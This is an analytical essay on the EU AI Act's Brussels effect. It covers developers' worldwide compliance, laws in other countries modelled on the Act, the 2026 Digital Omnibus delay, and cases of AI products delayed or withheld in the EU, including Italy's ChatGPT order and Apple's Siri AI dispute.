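| Part | Example of an EU duty | Can the developer confine it to the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Respect copyright opt-outs | Only by training a second model |
| Weights | Evaluate the model for systemic risk | Hardly, if it sells the same weights everywhere |
| Security | Protect the weights from theft | Hardly, since a copy stolen in Iowa is the model used in Paris |
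| Company organisation | Decide who is responsible for systemic risk | Hardly, with one management and one research staff |
| Documentation | Give the AI Office technical documents | Yes, it can withhold them from everyone else |
| Filters | Block certain answers | Easily, by the user's country |
| Data settings | Let users object to the use of their data | Easily, by account |
| Notices and labels | Tell users that they are talking to an AI | Easily, in the interface |

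The duties on company organisation come from the Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must allocate responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough money, staff, information and computing power. A company could set up a risk committee just for Europe, but that committee would decide little if the people who choose what to train and release work in San Francisco.

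Evaluation is less uniform than the table suggests, because a developer that finds a danger may not fix it everywhere. Suppose an evaluation for the AI Office shows that a model sold worldwide gives hackers useful help. The developer could retrain the model, which would also protect people outside Europe, or it could add a filter that works only in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to feel pressure to fix such problems worldwide, partly because an American court might ask why a company ignored a danger it knew about. They also speculated that some companies would separate their products to avoid this pressure.

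Developers can also split training data by where it comes from. In 2024 X agreed with the Irish data protection regulator to stop training its chatbot, Grok, on certain public posts by people in the EU. The European rule protected only Europeans' data, so X did not have to give up American users' posts, even though people everywhere then used the same model.

If a developer changes an open-weight model's weights to comply with EU rules, everyone who downloads that version gets the change. Filters and account settings on the developer's own website don't carry over to downloaded copies, so they don't protect people who run the model themselves, even in Europe.

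### What the 2022 forecast got right

Siegmann and Anderljung published their analysis in August 2022, two years before the AI Act entered into force. They analyzed the Commission's draft of April 2021, which focused on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as medical devices and hiring software. The draft set no special duties for general-purpose models, although the EU's governments were already discussing some. They tentatively concluded that parts of the Act would probably spread *de facto*, mainly through large American technology companies.

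| Part of the Act | Forecast in 2022 | Main reason | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices and other regulated products | Likely to spread | Makers tend to sell one product worldwide, and repeating safety studies is expensive | Duties postponed to August 2028 |
| Hiring and worker management | Plausible | Buyers may value EU compliance, but employers' needs differ by region | Duties postponed to December 2027 |
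| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Changes during training are expensive to duplicate | Duties apply; evidence mixed |
| Notices about chatbots and AI-generated content | Possible, but probably a weak effect | Cheap to apply everywhere, but also cheap to confine to Europe | Duties apply since August 2026 |
| Banned uses | Mostly unlikely | A company can simply not offer the banned product in the EU | Ban enforceable since August 2026 |

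Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the later dates for the rules on high-risk systems. Because of this delay, nobody can yet check the most confident part of the forecast, which concerned medical devices and similar products. This summer's simplification of the Act did not delay or change the duties for the most capable general-purpose models (Constantin, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, 2026).

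Siegmann and Anderljung also expected rules on risk management, documentation, robustness and cybersecurity to spread most easily, since a company can do much of this work once and reuse it everywhere. They found rules on data harder to predict. Such rules could spread because they affect the start of development, but a rule that systems for Europe must be trained on European data would force companies to make separate versions. Most of the Act's final duties for the most capable models are of the types they expected to spread.

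Two of their assumptions hold less well now. The first was that a *de facto* effect in China was unlikely, because most of the dominant Chinese technology companies did not operate abroad and those that did already had separate products. Chinese developers now release open-weight models that people use all over the world. The second was that American regulation would be weaker than the EU's. That is still true at the federal level, but the new state laws on frontier models overlap with the AI Act, which makes it harder to tell which law caused a company to act.

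### Who signed the Code of Practice

Signatories to the Code of Practice have told the European Commission how they intend to comply. In return, the Commission promises them less paperwork and focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. As of September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters and one, xAI, that had signed only the chapter on safety and security.

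| Developer | Home country | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI | United States | All three chapters |
| Mistral AI | France | All three chapters |
| Aleph Alpha | Germany | All three chapters |
| Cohere | Canada | All three chapters |
| xAI | United States | Safety and security only |
| Meta | United States | Not signed |
| Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | China | Not signed |

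Before the first companies signed the EU's AI Code, Meta announced that it would not sign, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the AI Act. When xAI signed the safety chapter, it called the copyright provisions an overreach.

xAI's choice fits the cost comparison. A developer of frontier models already tests them, so the extra cost of applying the safety chapter worldwide may be small. Respecting copyright opt-outs could cost much more, because the developer would lose the material for its customers everywhere, or else have to train a second model. The comparison can't prove that this was xAI's reason, and Meta refused the safety chapter too.

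The list of signatories is weak evidence about what companies do outside Europe. Signing commits a company to a way of proving that it complies with EU law, but the company could still do less elsewhere. A missing signature also does not show that a company has ignored the rules, which apply to Meta and xAI as much as to Google.

### Whether developers apply the rules worldwide

A developer's safety framework describes how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them, and generally covers the whole company. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains in one document how its practices fit both California's law and the EU's Code. One would expect a single company-wide document based on the table of product parts, because OpenAI would gain little from a separate risk process for Europe.

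The benefits of model reports spread less completely to other countries. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, with the results of their evaluations and the measures they have taken. People in Jakarta use the same models, so they may benefit from this work. But the Code doesn't require developers to send the reports to Indonesian officials, who have to rely on what the companies choose to publish.

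Training-data summaries, by contrast, reach people outside the EU even if the developer has no wish to extend the rule. Once a developer posts a summary on a public website, a novelist in Toronto can read it as easily as a novelist in Berlin. However, the Commission's requests to more than 30 developers suggest that compliance has been patchy.

OpenAI gives the EU some credit. Its *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) says the company has strengthened safety, security, transparency and the labelling of content's origin "in line with the EU framework". OpenAI published it two days before the AI Office could start imposing fines, when the company had an obvious interest in sounding cooperative.

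A broader survey suggests that the effect outside the frontier companies is real but small. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo* reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. Only 13 percent had a formal AI governance framework, and 53 percent of those cited the AI Act in their governance disclosures. Of the companies citing the Act, 47 percent had their headquarters outside the EU. Multiplying these figures gives about 96 companies outside the EU, or roughly 3 percent of the sample.

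Hajdari's article describes these companies as having no legal obligation to follow the Act, but their location alone doesn't establish that. An American company that sells AI systems in Germany may well have duties under the Act, and the analysis found the citations concentrated where companies had the strongest market reasons to adapt. Citing a law is also weak evidence of what a company does in practice. Only 12.4 percent of all the companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions.

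### Whether developers would have done the same anyway

Much of what the Code calls for predates it. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish similar frameworks. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's safety measures with existing industry practices in July 2025, before the first companies signed. In *A primer on the EU AI Act*, OpenAI says signing "reinforces" measures it had pioneered over several years.

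In the cost comparison, a company that already evaluates its models everywhere has a *c* and a *g* close to zero. It will choose the worldwide option, and an observer will see a European rule in force around the world even though the rule has changed nothing. The dates don't quite settle whether the EU law prompted the companies' practices, since the EU published its first draft in 2021 and companies may have prepared for it. But the earliest frameworks look more like the companies' own response to their models' growing abilities, and the promises in Seoul came from a diplomatic process outside the EU.

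American rules are another possible explanation. California has required safety disclosures since January 2026, five months after the EU's duties began to apply. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Meta signed despite having rejected the EU's Code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development and outside evaluators that month without mentioning Europe, although Constantin notes that the EU already required much of what he described.

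These causes are difficult to separate by comparing companies. The AI Act applies to both Google, which signed the Code, and Meta, which didn't, so neither shows how a developer behaves outside the Act. A better comparison would be a frontier developer with no European business and no presence in California, but the Chinese developers that come closest differ from American ones in too many other ways.

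Comparing the EU's duties with one another is a better way to judge its influence. Developers had their own reasons to test models and protect weights, and American states now require some of the same work. Developers had much less reason to describe their training data, because doing so can expose them to copyright claims and help competitors. California has a similar disclosure law, but it took effect five months after the EU's. Full and punctual summaries of training data would therefore have been good evidence that the EU had changed developers' behaviour. The gaps in compliance suggest that the EU's influence is weakest where its rules require something developers did not already want to do.

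The EU's rules may matter more later, even where they have changed little so far. A company can abandon a voluntary evaluation when a competitor is about to overtake it and the test would delay a release by a month. Both *c* and *g* in the cost comparison rise in that situation, because the delay costs the company sales in Europe and elsewhere. But dropping the evaluation also risks a fine in the EU, and a company that sells the same version everywhere can't limit the testing to Europe. The rule would then preserve a worldwide practice that began voluntarily, provided the AI Office notices when a company stops.

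## Whether other governments copy the EU's rules

A company that voluntarily applies EU rules in Indonesia can stop at any time, unless Indonesia passes a law modelled on the EU's. The spread of EU rules through such laws is called the *de jure* Brussels effect. For a frontier developer, each new law can add a regulator with its own power to demand documents or impose fines, even if the duties resemble the EU's.

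Companies sometimes encourage governments to copy the EU's rules. In Bradford's account, an exporter that already pays to meet EU rules has a reason to lobby for the same rules at home, so that its local competitors pay too. Governments may also copy the rules to save effort. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, point out that many countries are short of the technical knowledge that AI rules require, and that some might leave the difficult parts to the EU.

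### How to tell a copy from a similar law

Two laws can be similar without either being a copy of the other. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI uses the definition of an AI system written by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the AI Act's definition has similar wording. A country with a similar definition may have taken it from the OECD rather than the EU. Legislators worried about faked videos will probably all think of requiring labels, whether or not they have read the AI Act.

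Convincing evidence that a law copies the EU's AI Act must come from both the law's text and its history. The text should share features with the AI Act that legislators would be unlikely to invent independently, such as its risk classes, its list of high-risk uses or a particular numerical threshold. The history should include a record that the drafters used the EU text, such as a minister's report or an interview with a sponsor. Shared features alone make a law only a possible case of copying. A record alone is not enough either, because the drafters may have read the AI Act and decided against following it.

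*Brussels effect or experimentalism* (Crum, 2025) lists California's 2018 privacy law and Brazil's 2020 data protection law among those the GDPR inspired. But governments followed the GDPR partly to keep personal data flowing between their countries and the EU, and the AI Act offers no comparable reward. A Korean developer can sell in the EU as long as it obeys the AI Act there, regardless of what Korean law requires.

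### Five countries compared

| Country | Position by late 2026 | Features shared with the AI Act | Record of drafters using it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | AI law in force since 1 March 2026 | Risk classes, banned acts, duties for high-risk systems | Yes | Partial copy |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act in force since 22 January 2026 | Duties for sensitive uses, a computing threshold, labels | Yes, alongside the United States | Selective borrowing |
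| Brazil | Bill of 2023 not passed by the end of July 2026 | Risk classes, duties on providers | Outside comparisons only | Unfinished candidate |
| Japan | 2025 law to promote AI, with no fines | Few | None found | Not a copy |
| United Kingdom | No general AI statute | Few | None found | Not a copy |

Vietnam has come closest to copying the EU's AI Act. In *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia says many concepts in Vietnam's AI law are taken from the Act. The law's safeguards for high-risk systems draw on EU and South Korean models, according to Asia News Network's *Vietnam's National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence*. The Vietnamese journal VJST reported that the draft also covered foreign organisations that supply AI results used in Vietnam. The AI Act has a similar clause on output used in the EU.

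Vietnam's government asked its science ministry to draft an AI law in late August 2025, and the ministry published a draft about a month later, according to IAPP's *Vietnam's draft AI law*. That is very little time to design such a law from scratch. Still, Vietnam changed what it borrowed. The draft had four levels of risk, like the AI Act, but the final law has three, as VietnamPlus reports in *AI law takes effect, anchors national governance framework*. The final law also puts more emphasis on digital sovereignty, meaning national control over technology and data.

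**South Korea** borrowed more selectively. Its legislators had discussed an AI law since 2021, and the final act merged 19 bills. The act's central term, "high-impact AI", came from Lee Haemin, a member of parliament. In Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*, Lee said that Korea needed a law between the European and American approaches. Lee added that "high-impact" covers much the same industries as the EU's "high-risk", but was meant to protect everyone an AI system affects, including people who never use it.

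South Korea's duties also resemble the EU's. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists human oversight, documentation and a meaningful explanation of the system's results. Companies must also try to assess the effect on fundamental rights. But South Korea left out the EU AI Act's class of banned uses. When campaigners objected, Lee replied that you cannot regulate imagination.

Korea's rules for the largest models also appear to combine the EU's method with an American threshold. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined rules in the EU and 19 countries that have no frontier developer. Only the EU and Korea identified the models they regulate by a measure of capability, such as training compute, or by official designation. Most of the others used a written description. Korea's threshold, however,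 is 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's and the same as California's.

Hays, a commentator quoted in IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, saw no Brussels effect in the Korean law because it avoids what he considers European over-regulation and deals with more immediate problems, such as labelling. That is a good reason to call it a different law from the EU's AI Act, but it doesn't show that the Koreans ignored the EU law. Lee's account suggests that they considered it and chose to do less.

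A bill in **Brazil** would sort AI systems into risk classes and require providers to assess their systems and report serious incidents. Schwab and colleagues found that it was still pending in the legislature more than three years after it was introduced. Brazil's binding rules are narrower. One resolution governs the courts' own use of AI and requires them to report harmful events involving generative AI within 72 hours, and another covers synthetic election material. Neither applies to developers of frontier models.

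In *Burying the Brussels Effect*, the Washington think tank CEPA found only Canada and Brazil drafting frameworks similar to the EU's, although Peru had already passed two laws that echoed the EU framework. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended.

**Japan** relies mainly on guidelines. Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents. Japan addressed each of these, but not with binding rules. Japan may even have influenced the EU on one point. It chaired the G7's Hiroshima Process, which produced voluntary commitments for the most advanced AI systems in 2023, before the EU had settled its own duties for such models.

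In July 2024 the United Kingdom promised a law on the most powerful AI models, but it has not enacted one. Its existing documents mostly give public bodies the job of watching for risks. Schwab and colleagues identified provisions that assign risk assessment to the state, and about a third of them are in UK documents. Such provisions do not change the developer's own duties.

The study by Schwab and colleagues is biased in the EU's favor because they built their categories partly from the AI Act. They also counted only rules connected to general-purpose AI, so they would miss a country that copied the EU's rules on, say, hiring software, and their sample did not include Vietnam. Still, their main result for frontier developers is hard to dismiss. Outside the EU, none of the countries they studied legally required developers to evaluate their models. Other governments have copied the EU's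 approach to sensitive uses of AI, but hardly any have put its most demanding duties for models into law.

### China as another model

China had binding rules on generative AI before the EU did, so other governments could have copied those instead. Crum notes that Bradford, in her 2023 book *Digital Empires*, sees China's state-centred model of digital regulation gaining ground, particularly in non-democratic countries. Her claim is about technology regulation in general. Showing that China's AI rules had spread would require a foreign law that shares features of the Interim Measures, such as registering algorithms that can sway public opinion, and a record that its drafters drew on the Measures.

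The accounts of Vietnam's AI law name the EU and South Korea as models, although a one-party state on China's border might be expected to show Chinese influence. The law's emphasis on digital sovereignty is consistent with Chinese thinking, but also with French and Indian thinking.

### Three views of the AI Act's influence

The comparison between countries gives only limited support to the most ambitious view, which is that the AI Act will set the world's standard. Vietnam's case supports it, but Japan and Britain chose other approaches, and Brazil's bill has not become law. EU governments used almost those words about the Act when they approved it in May 2024, and Bradford wrote that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect". Supporters of this view argue that the EU regulated early, has a reputation for strict and competent rules, and offers a complete text to governments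 that need one quickly.

Several authors doubted from the start that other governments would copy the EU's rules. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published in 2022, forecast only a limited Brussels effect. Almada, in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, identifies two obstacles to copying the Act. It depends on institutions that other places may lack, and it reflects political compromises made for Europe. A country could quickly copy the duty to meet technical standards, but it would need much longer to build the bodies that write the standards and check products against them.

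Almada and Radu raise a different objection, that copying could succeed and still defeat the EU's purpose. They note that the EU can't legislate on fundamental rights simply to protect them, so it based the AI Act mainly on its power to regulate the single market and used the form of a product-safety law. Such laws treat risk as the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity. This works tolerably well for a medical device that may overheat, but badly for a hiring tool that puts one group at a slight disadvantage in thousands of decisions, because each decision may look minor and the damage lies in the total. Some harms to dignity or democracy also can't sensibly be given a number.

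Most other governments don't have the EU's constitutional problem and could protect rights directly. If they copy the Act instead, they may needlessly copy its weaknesses, while companies and the public assume that meeting a strict European standard is enough. Copying the Act's text can therefore limit how far the policy behind it spreads.

Almada and Radu feared that the EU was also weakening an alternative, the AI treaty that the Council of Europe was negotiating around principles of human rights and democracy. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and has 46 member states. In November 2022 EU governments authorised the Commission to negotiate for them, and under the draft instructions it was to seek a treaty fully compatible with the AI Act. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, but it's impossible to tell from the text alone how much the Commission's pressure changed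 it.

*Risk without borders*, from the Spanish think tank the Elcano Royal Institute, compared the AI Act with nine malicious uses of AI. It found that the Act covers state surveillance extensively, four other uses partly, and four, including bioweapons, hardly at all. Much of this limited coverage was deliberate, because other European laws already deal with fraud, cyberattacks and online platforms. A government that copies only the AI Act doesn't get those other laws.

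There is still little evidence for the side effect. Vietnam is the best place to test it, because its law requires providers to classify their own systems by risk before deployment, much as a product-safety law would. But the test would have to compare people's protection under the law with what they would have had without it, and Vietnam previously had only a few general provisions on AI. Almada and Radu themselves thought the harm was more likely to come from companies' worldwide practices than from copied laws.

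Crum doubts that the EU is leading other governments. He draws on the theory of "experimentalist governance", developed by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, in which several governments face the same uncertain problem with no central rule-maker. Each tries its own approach, watches the others and copies what seems to work. Crum expects this with AI for two main reasons. Nobody knows the technology's risks well enough to write a final standard, and the AI Act leaves much of its content to later standards, codes and negotiations with companies. The Act also contains two competing designs, with national authorities supervising most high-risk systems and the AI Office supervising general-purpose models. Other governments therefore don't yet have a finished model to copy.

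Korea fits this account very well. Its legislators combined high-risk duties from one side with a lighter touch from the other, and Vietnam's drafters then looked at Korea as well as the EU. Korea's rejection of the AI Act's outright bans fits less well, because Crum thought those bans were among the parts most likely to be copied, given how specific they are.

His theory is also difficult to prove wrong. It allows countries to converge on what works or to stay different if their circumstances differ, so almost any pattern of laws is compatible with it. Its more demanding claim is that learning should go in both directions, with the EU changing its rules because of what it sees elsewhere. The EU did change its rules in 2026, but it gave its own difficulties as the reason.

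### The Digital Omnibus and the delay

The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744) took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text.

| Rules | Earlier date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
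| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The recitals in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay of the high-risk duties to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which made compliance more expensive than expected. Some products will stay exempt even after the new dates. A hiring tool already on the market on 2 December 2027 generally stays outside the duties until its maker changes the design significantly. If the tool is intended for a public authority, the provider and the authority have until August 2030 to comply. The postponement therefore gives companies another 16 months to launch tools that avoid the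 duties.

Before the Omnibus text was final, Elcano warned that it signalled a narrowing of the Act and could damage the EU's reputation. This is plausible, because a minister in Brasília or Nairobi who wants to copy the high-risk rules can't cite even one year of their operation in Europe, and opponents can reply that the EU itself wasn't ready. Anton Leicht, a critic whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, already cites repeated delays when he argues that countries without frontier developers should concentrate on how AI is used.

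Governments' behaviour so far gives the claim less support. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025. Vietnam's National Assembly passed its law three weeks later, and Korea's took effect the following January. Neither case is a strong test, because the Vietnamese text was nearly finished and the Korean act was already law. Brazil's bill had stalled before the proposal, so its failure to pass proves nothing either. A legislator citing the Omnibus as a reason to postpone or soften a bill would be better evidence.

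The Omnibus also tightened some rules. Its new ban fills a gap that Elcano had criticised, and it gives the AI Office power to inspect the European premises of companies whose AI systems it supervises directly. The main duties of frontier developers did not change, so the delay is little evidence of whether the EU's rules for their models are worth copying.

Korea and Vietnam will see how companies cope with their rules before the EU's first high-risk duties begin. Korea's duties already apply. Vietnam's law gives systems already in use 12 to 18 months to comply, depending on the field, according to LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025). The last of those periods ends around September 2027, three months before the EU's duties start. If the EU then adjusts its own rules based on what happened in Korea and Vietnam, that will be the two-way learning Crum's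 theory requires.

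## Models delayed in or withheld from the EU

A developer that objects to an EU rule can keep its product out of the EU. Journalists tend to call a product that is unavailable there "blocked", regardless of who made the decision. The word covers four situations, which leave people in the EU with different options.

| Situation | Who decides | Example | What people could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
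| Order to stop | A regulator | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | ChatGPT, by disguising their location |
| Delay | The company | Claude 3 Opus on the web, 2024 | The same model through the API |
| Refusal to release | The company | Siri AI on iPhones, 2026 | Siri AI on a Mac |
| Licence exclusion | The company | Meta's Llama models that handle images, since 2024 | Other firms' products built on those models |

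Apple describes Siri AI, its new assistant, as delayed in the EU, but it gave no release date when it announced the delay. Until Apple releases it there, iPhone owners may see no difference between a delay and a refusal.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages. ChatGPT also made false statements about real people. Ten days earlier, a bug had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. OpenAI could hardly run ChatGPT without users' data, so it blocked access from Italy.

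OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, so any national authority could act against it independently. It has since moved its European service to an Irish subsidiary, and Ireland's regulator now takes the lead. The Garante later issued a similar order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

On 11 April the Garante listed the changes it wanted, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had published a fuller privacy notice, added an age check for Italian users and given people across Europe a form to object to the use of their data for training. The Garante did not get everything it wanted, because OpenAI said it was technically impossible to correct a false statement about a person and offered to erase the information instead. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in the same investigation, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

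### What the Centre for the Governance of AI counted

Orders like this are rare, and most gaps result from companies' own decisions. In June 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published the most systematic count of these gaps, *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026, and compares their availability in the EU and the UK with that in the United States.

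| Measure | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model | 71 days, web app only | None |

The study contains 68 instances of delay or non-release. Eleven percent of 375 is about 41 and 7 percent is about 26, so the total apparently counts a model twice if it was late in both places.

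GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 instances mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main obstacle, particularly where companies trained on personal data, and products that handle images, sound or live video faced more difficulty than text products. Nine instances had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. Meta, which had the highest rate of the four companies, gives most of its models away and so has less to lose by skipping a market.

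Delays became less common. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model came late to the EU or the UK, although developers offered a few models, including Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5 Cyber, only to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that companies had built up their compliance departments and had more reason to sell widely, and that regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models. It now thinks American national security policy may be a greater barrier for Europeans, after a US order removed Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the restrictions on Fable have since ended.

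John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, wants policymakers to treat delayed access as one factor when they design AI rules, Markeviciute reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*.

### How far the study can identify causes

The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely main reason in each case. This works well when a regulator has announced an objection and the company postpones its launch the next day, but less well when the only evidence is the company's own explanation. A company would rather blame a regulator than admit that it was short of computers, which could make the count of 56 too high. But a company may keep quiet about a legal problem to avoid attention, which would make the count too low.

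The difference between the EU and the UK is better evidence, because their data protection laws are very similar. GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of the rules. Language may also explain some of the difference, since a product that works only in English is ready for the UK but not for most of the EU.

The count has two limits as evidence about regulation in general. It measures delay relative to the US release, so if a developer held a model back everywhere while it finished an evaluation for the AI Office, the count would show no delay. It also covers only language models from four companies, so it excludes Apple and its disputes with the EU.

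The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model releases. This finding offers limited reassurance because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied in only the last ten months of the data, and enforcement began after the data end. A developer that was unsure whether it complied could therefore release its model with little risk. The researchers warned that enforcement could create new barriers (Figueiredo, 2026, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*).

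Instead of complying or staying out of the EU, companies can sell a model there without completing the required paperwork, a response that a count of delayed releases would miss. AIAL reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that, five days after enforcement began, it had found 39 of the public training-data summaries that the Act requires and thought another 20 models lacked one.

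### Claude 3 Opus and the 71 days

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024. It was then the highest-ranked model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Programmers in the EU could use it through the API from the first day, but Anthropic's chat app did not open there until 14 May.

Europeans waited longer than 71 days for the app, which had been available in the United States and Britain since July 2023. Those who depended on it also missed almost the whole period in which Opus led, which ended when OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May.

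Anthropic does not seem to have publicly explained the wait. The API's earlier release suggests that the model itself was not the cause, since a problem such as personal data in its training text would have affected the API too. A consumer app makes the developer directly responsible for individual users' accounts, payments and conversations, while much of that responsibility falls on the business customer when a developer sells API access. Data protection is therefore a plausible cause, but so is the ordinary work of opening a consumer service in 27 countries.

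### Meta's licences for Llama

In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. BTW Media's *Meta pauses EU AI model rollout amid regulatory concerns* connects the decision with the GDPR. Because Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, it can't keep them out of Europe by blocking European visitors to a website, so it used the licence instead.

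Llama 3.2 followed in September 2024. Meta did not license the multimodal versions to anyone living in the EU or to any company with its principal place of business there, but the text-only versions remained available. Llama 4, released in April 2025, had the same exclusion, which applied to the whole family because every model could process images.

The Llama 4 terms exempt end users of products that contain the models. A start-up in Boston could therefore build a photo-sorting app on Llama 4 and sell it in Berlin, but a start-up in Berlin could not lawfully build the same app. The exclusion affects European developers most, and European consumers may hardly notice it. People in Berlin can still download a copy of the weights, but Meta could take legal action against them.

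The exception may also make the exclusion less effective at protecting the developer from obligations under the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines require a clear and unequivocal exclusion, and terms that let Europeans use finished products built on the model may not meet that standard.

### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

Apple's dispute concerns the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 competition law that applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses need to reach customers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper that controls an operating system to give other companies, free of charge, the same access to its features that its own services have. The gatekeeper may take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the system's integrity. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover, more than three times the AI Act's percentage for model providers.

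Apple first cited the DMA in June 2024, when it withheld Apple Intelligence, its package of AI features, from iPhones in the EU. The features arrived there in spring 2025, about five months after their US launch. On 8 June 2026, Apple cited the DMA again when it withheld Siri AI. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), the company said the Commission's reading of the law would force it to let any virtual assistant read messages, make purchases and control other apps without essential protections. It pointed to research showing that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos.

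Apple had proposed a "Trusted System Agent", an intermediary through which rival assistants would use the same functions as Siri. It wanted to launch Siri AI immediately and introduce the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied the next day that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* adds that nothing in the DMA prohibits the launch and that Apple offered no concrete proposal that would comply. The two accounts could describe the same plan, in which Siri AI launches first and its rivals get equal access over the following 18 months. Apple could call this a gradual rollout, and the Commission an exemption.

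Siri AI runs partly on Google's technology, so the outcome also affects frontier developers. If Apple launches it under the Commission's terms, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could demand the same depth of access to the iPhone that Siri AI has. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, sees phones as a bottleneck for AI services and argues that regulators must act before one company becomes dominant.

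The Commission has treated Google somewhat differently from Apple. Google's assistant, Gemini, was already on Android phones in Europe when the Commission began proceedings in January 2026 to specify how rivals should get equal access. Wolters Kluwer reports that Google has until 2027 to carry out the resulting measures. Apple, which had not launched yet, had to offer equal access from the first day. The reason for the difference is that a head start is easier to prevent than to undo, but this treatment also rewards a company for launching early.

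Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the matter with Virkkunen on 30 June. The dispute was still open in mid-August, when Lefebvre (2026) compared the two sides' versions in *Siri AI en Europe*. Apple extended Siri AI to more languages on 26 October, but none of its news headlines up to mid-November announced a launch on European iPhones.

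### Whether withholding proves that a rule costs too much

Critics of EU regulation often treat a missing product as proof that a rule is too burdensome. A commentary in Fortune (2025) listed Google's Gemini, Meta's assistant, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's video generator Sora as products that European law had held up. OpenAI opened Sora to the EU and the UK about six weeks later. Markeviciute (2026) argues more carefully that consumers can now see the delays the DMA causes and are entitled to ask what measurable benefits it brings.

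If a company hopes to change a rule, its decision to withhold a product from the EU doesn't show that following the rule would cost too much. Suppose a product would earn 100 a year in Europe for ten years, before the 50 a year it costs to follow the rule (the numbers are invented). Launching now earns 500 over the decade. Waiting a year earns 900 over the remaining nine years if the regulator drops the rule, or 450 if it doesn't. If the chance of the regulator dropping the rule is *p*, waiting earns an average of 450 + 450*p*, which exceeds 500 when *p* is above about 11 percent. The company would then withhold the product even though it could have made a profit every year under the rule.

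This calculation leaves out competitors, who might take the company's customers during the year of waiting. That risk matters a great deal for a chatbot, which users can easily replace, but less for Apple, because few people will change their phone over one missing feature. Bargaining is therefore a more plausible motive for Apple than for Anthropic in 2024.

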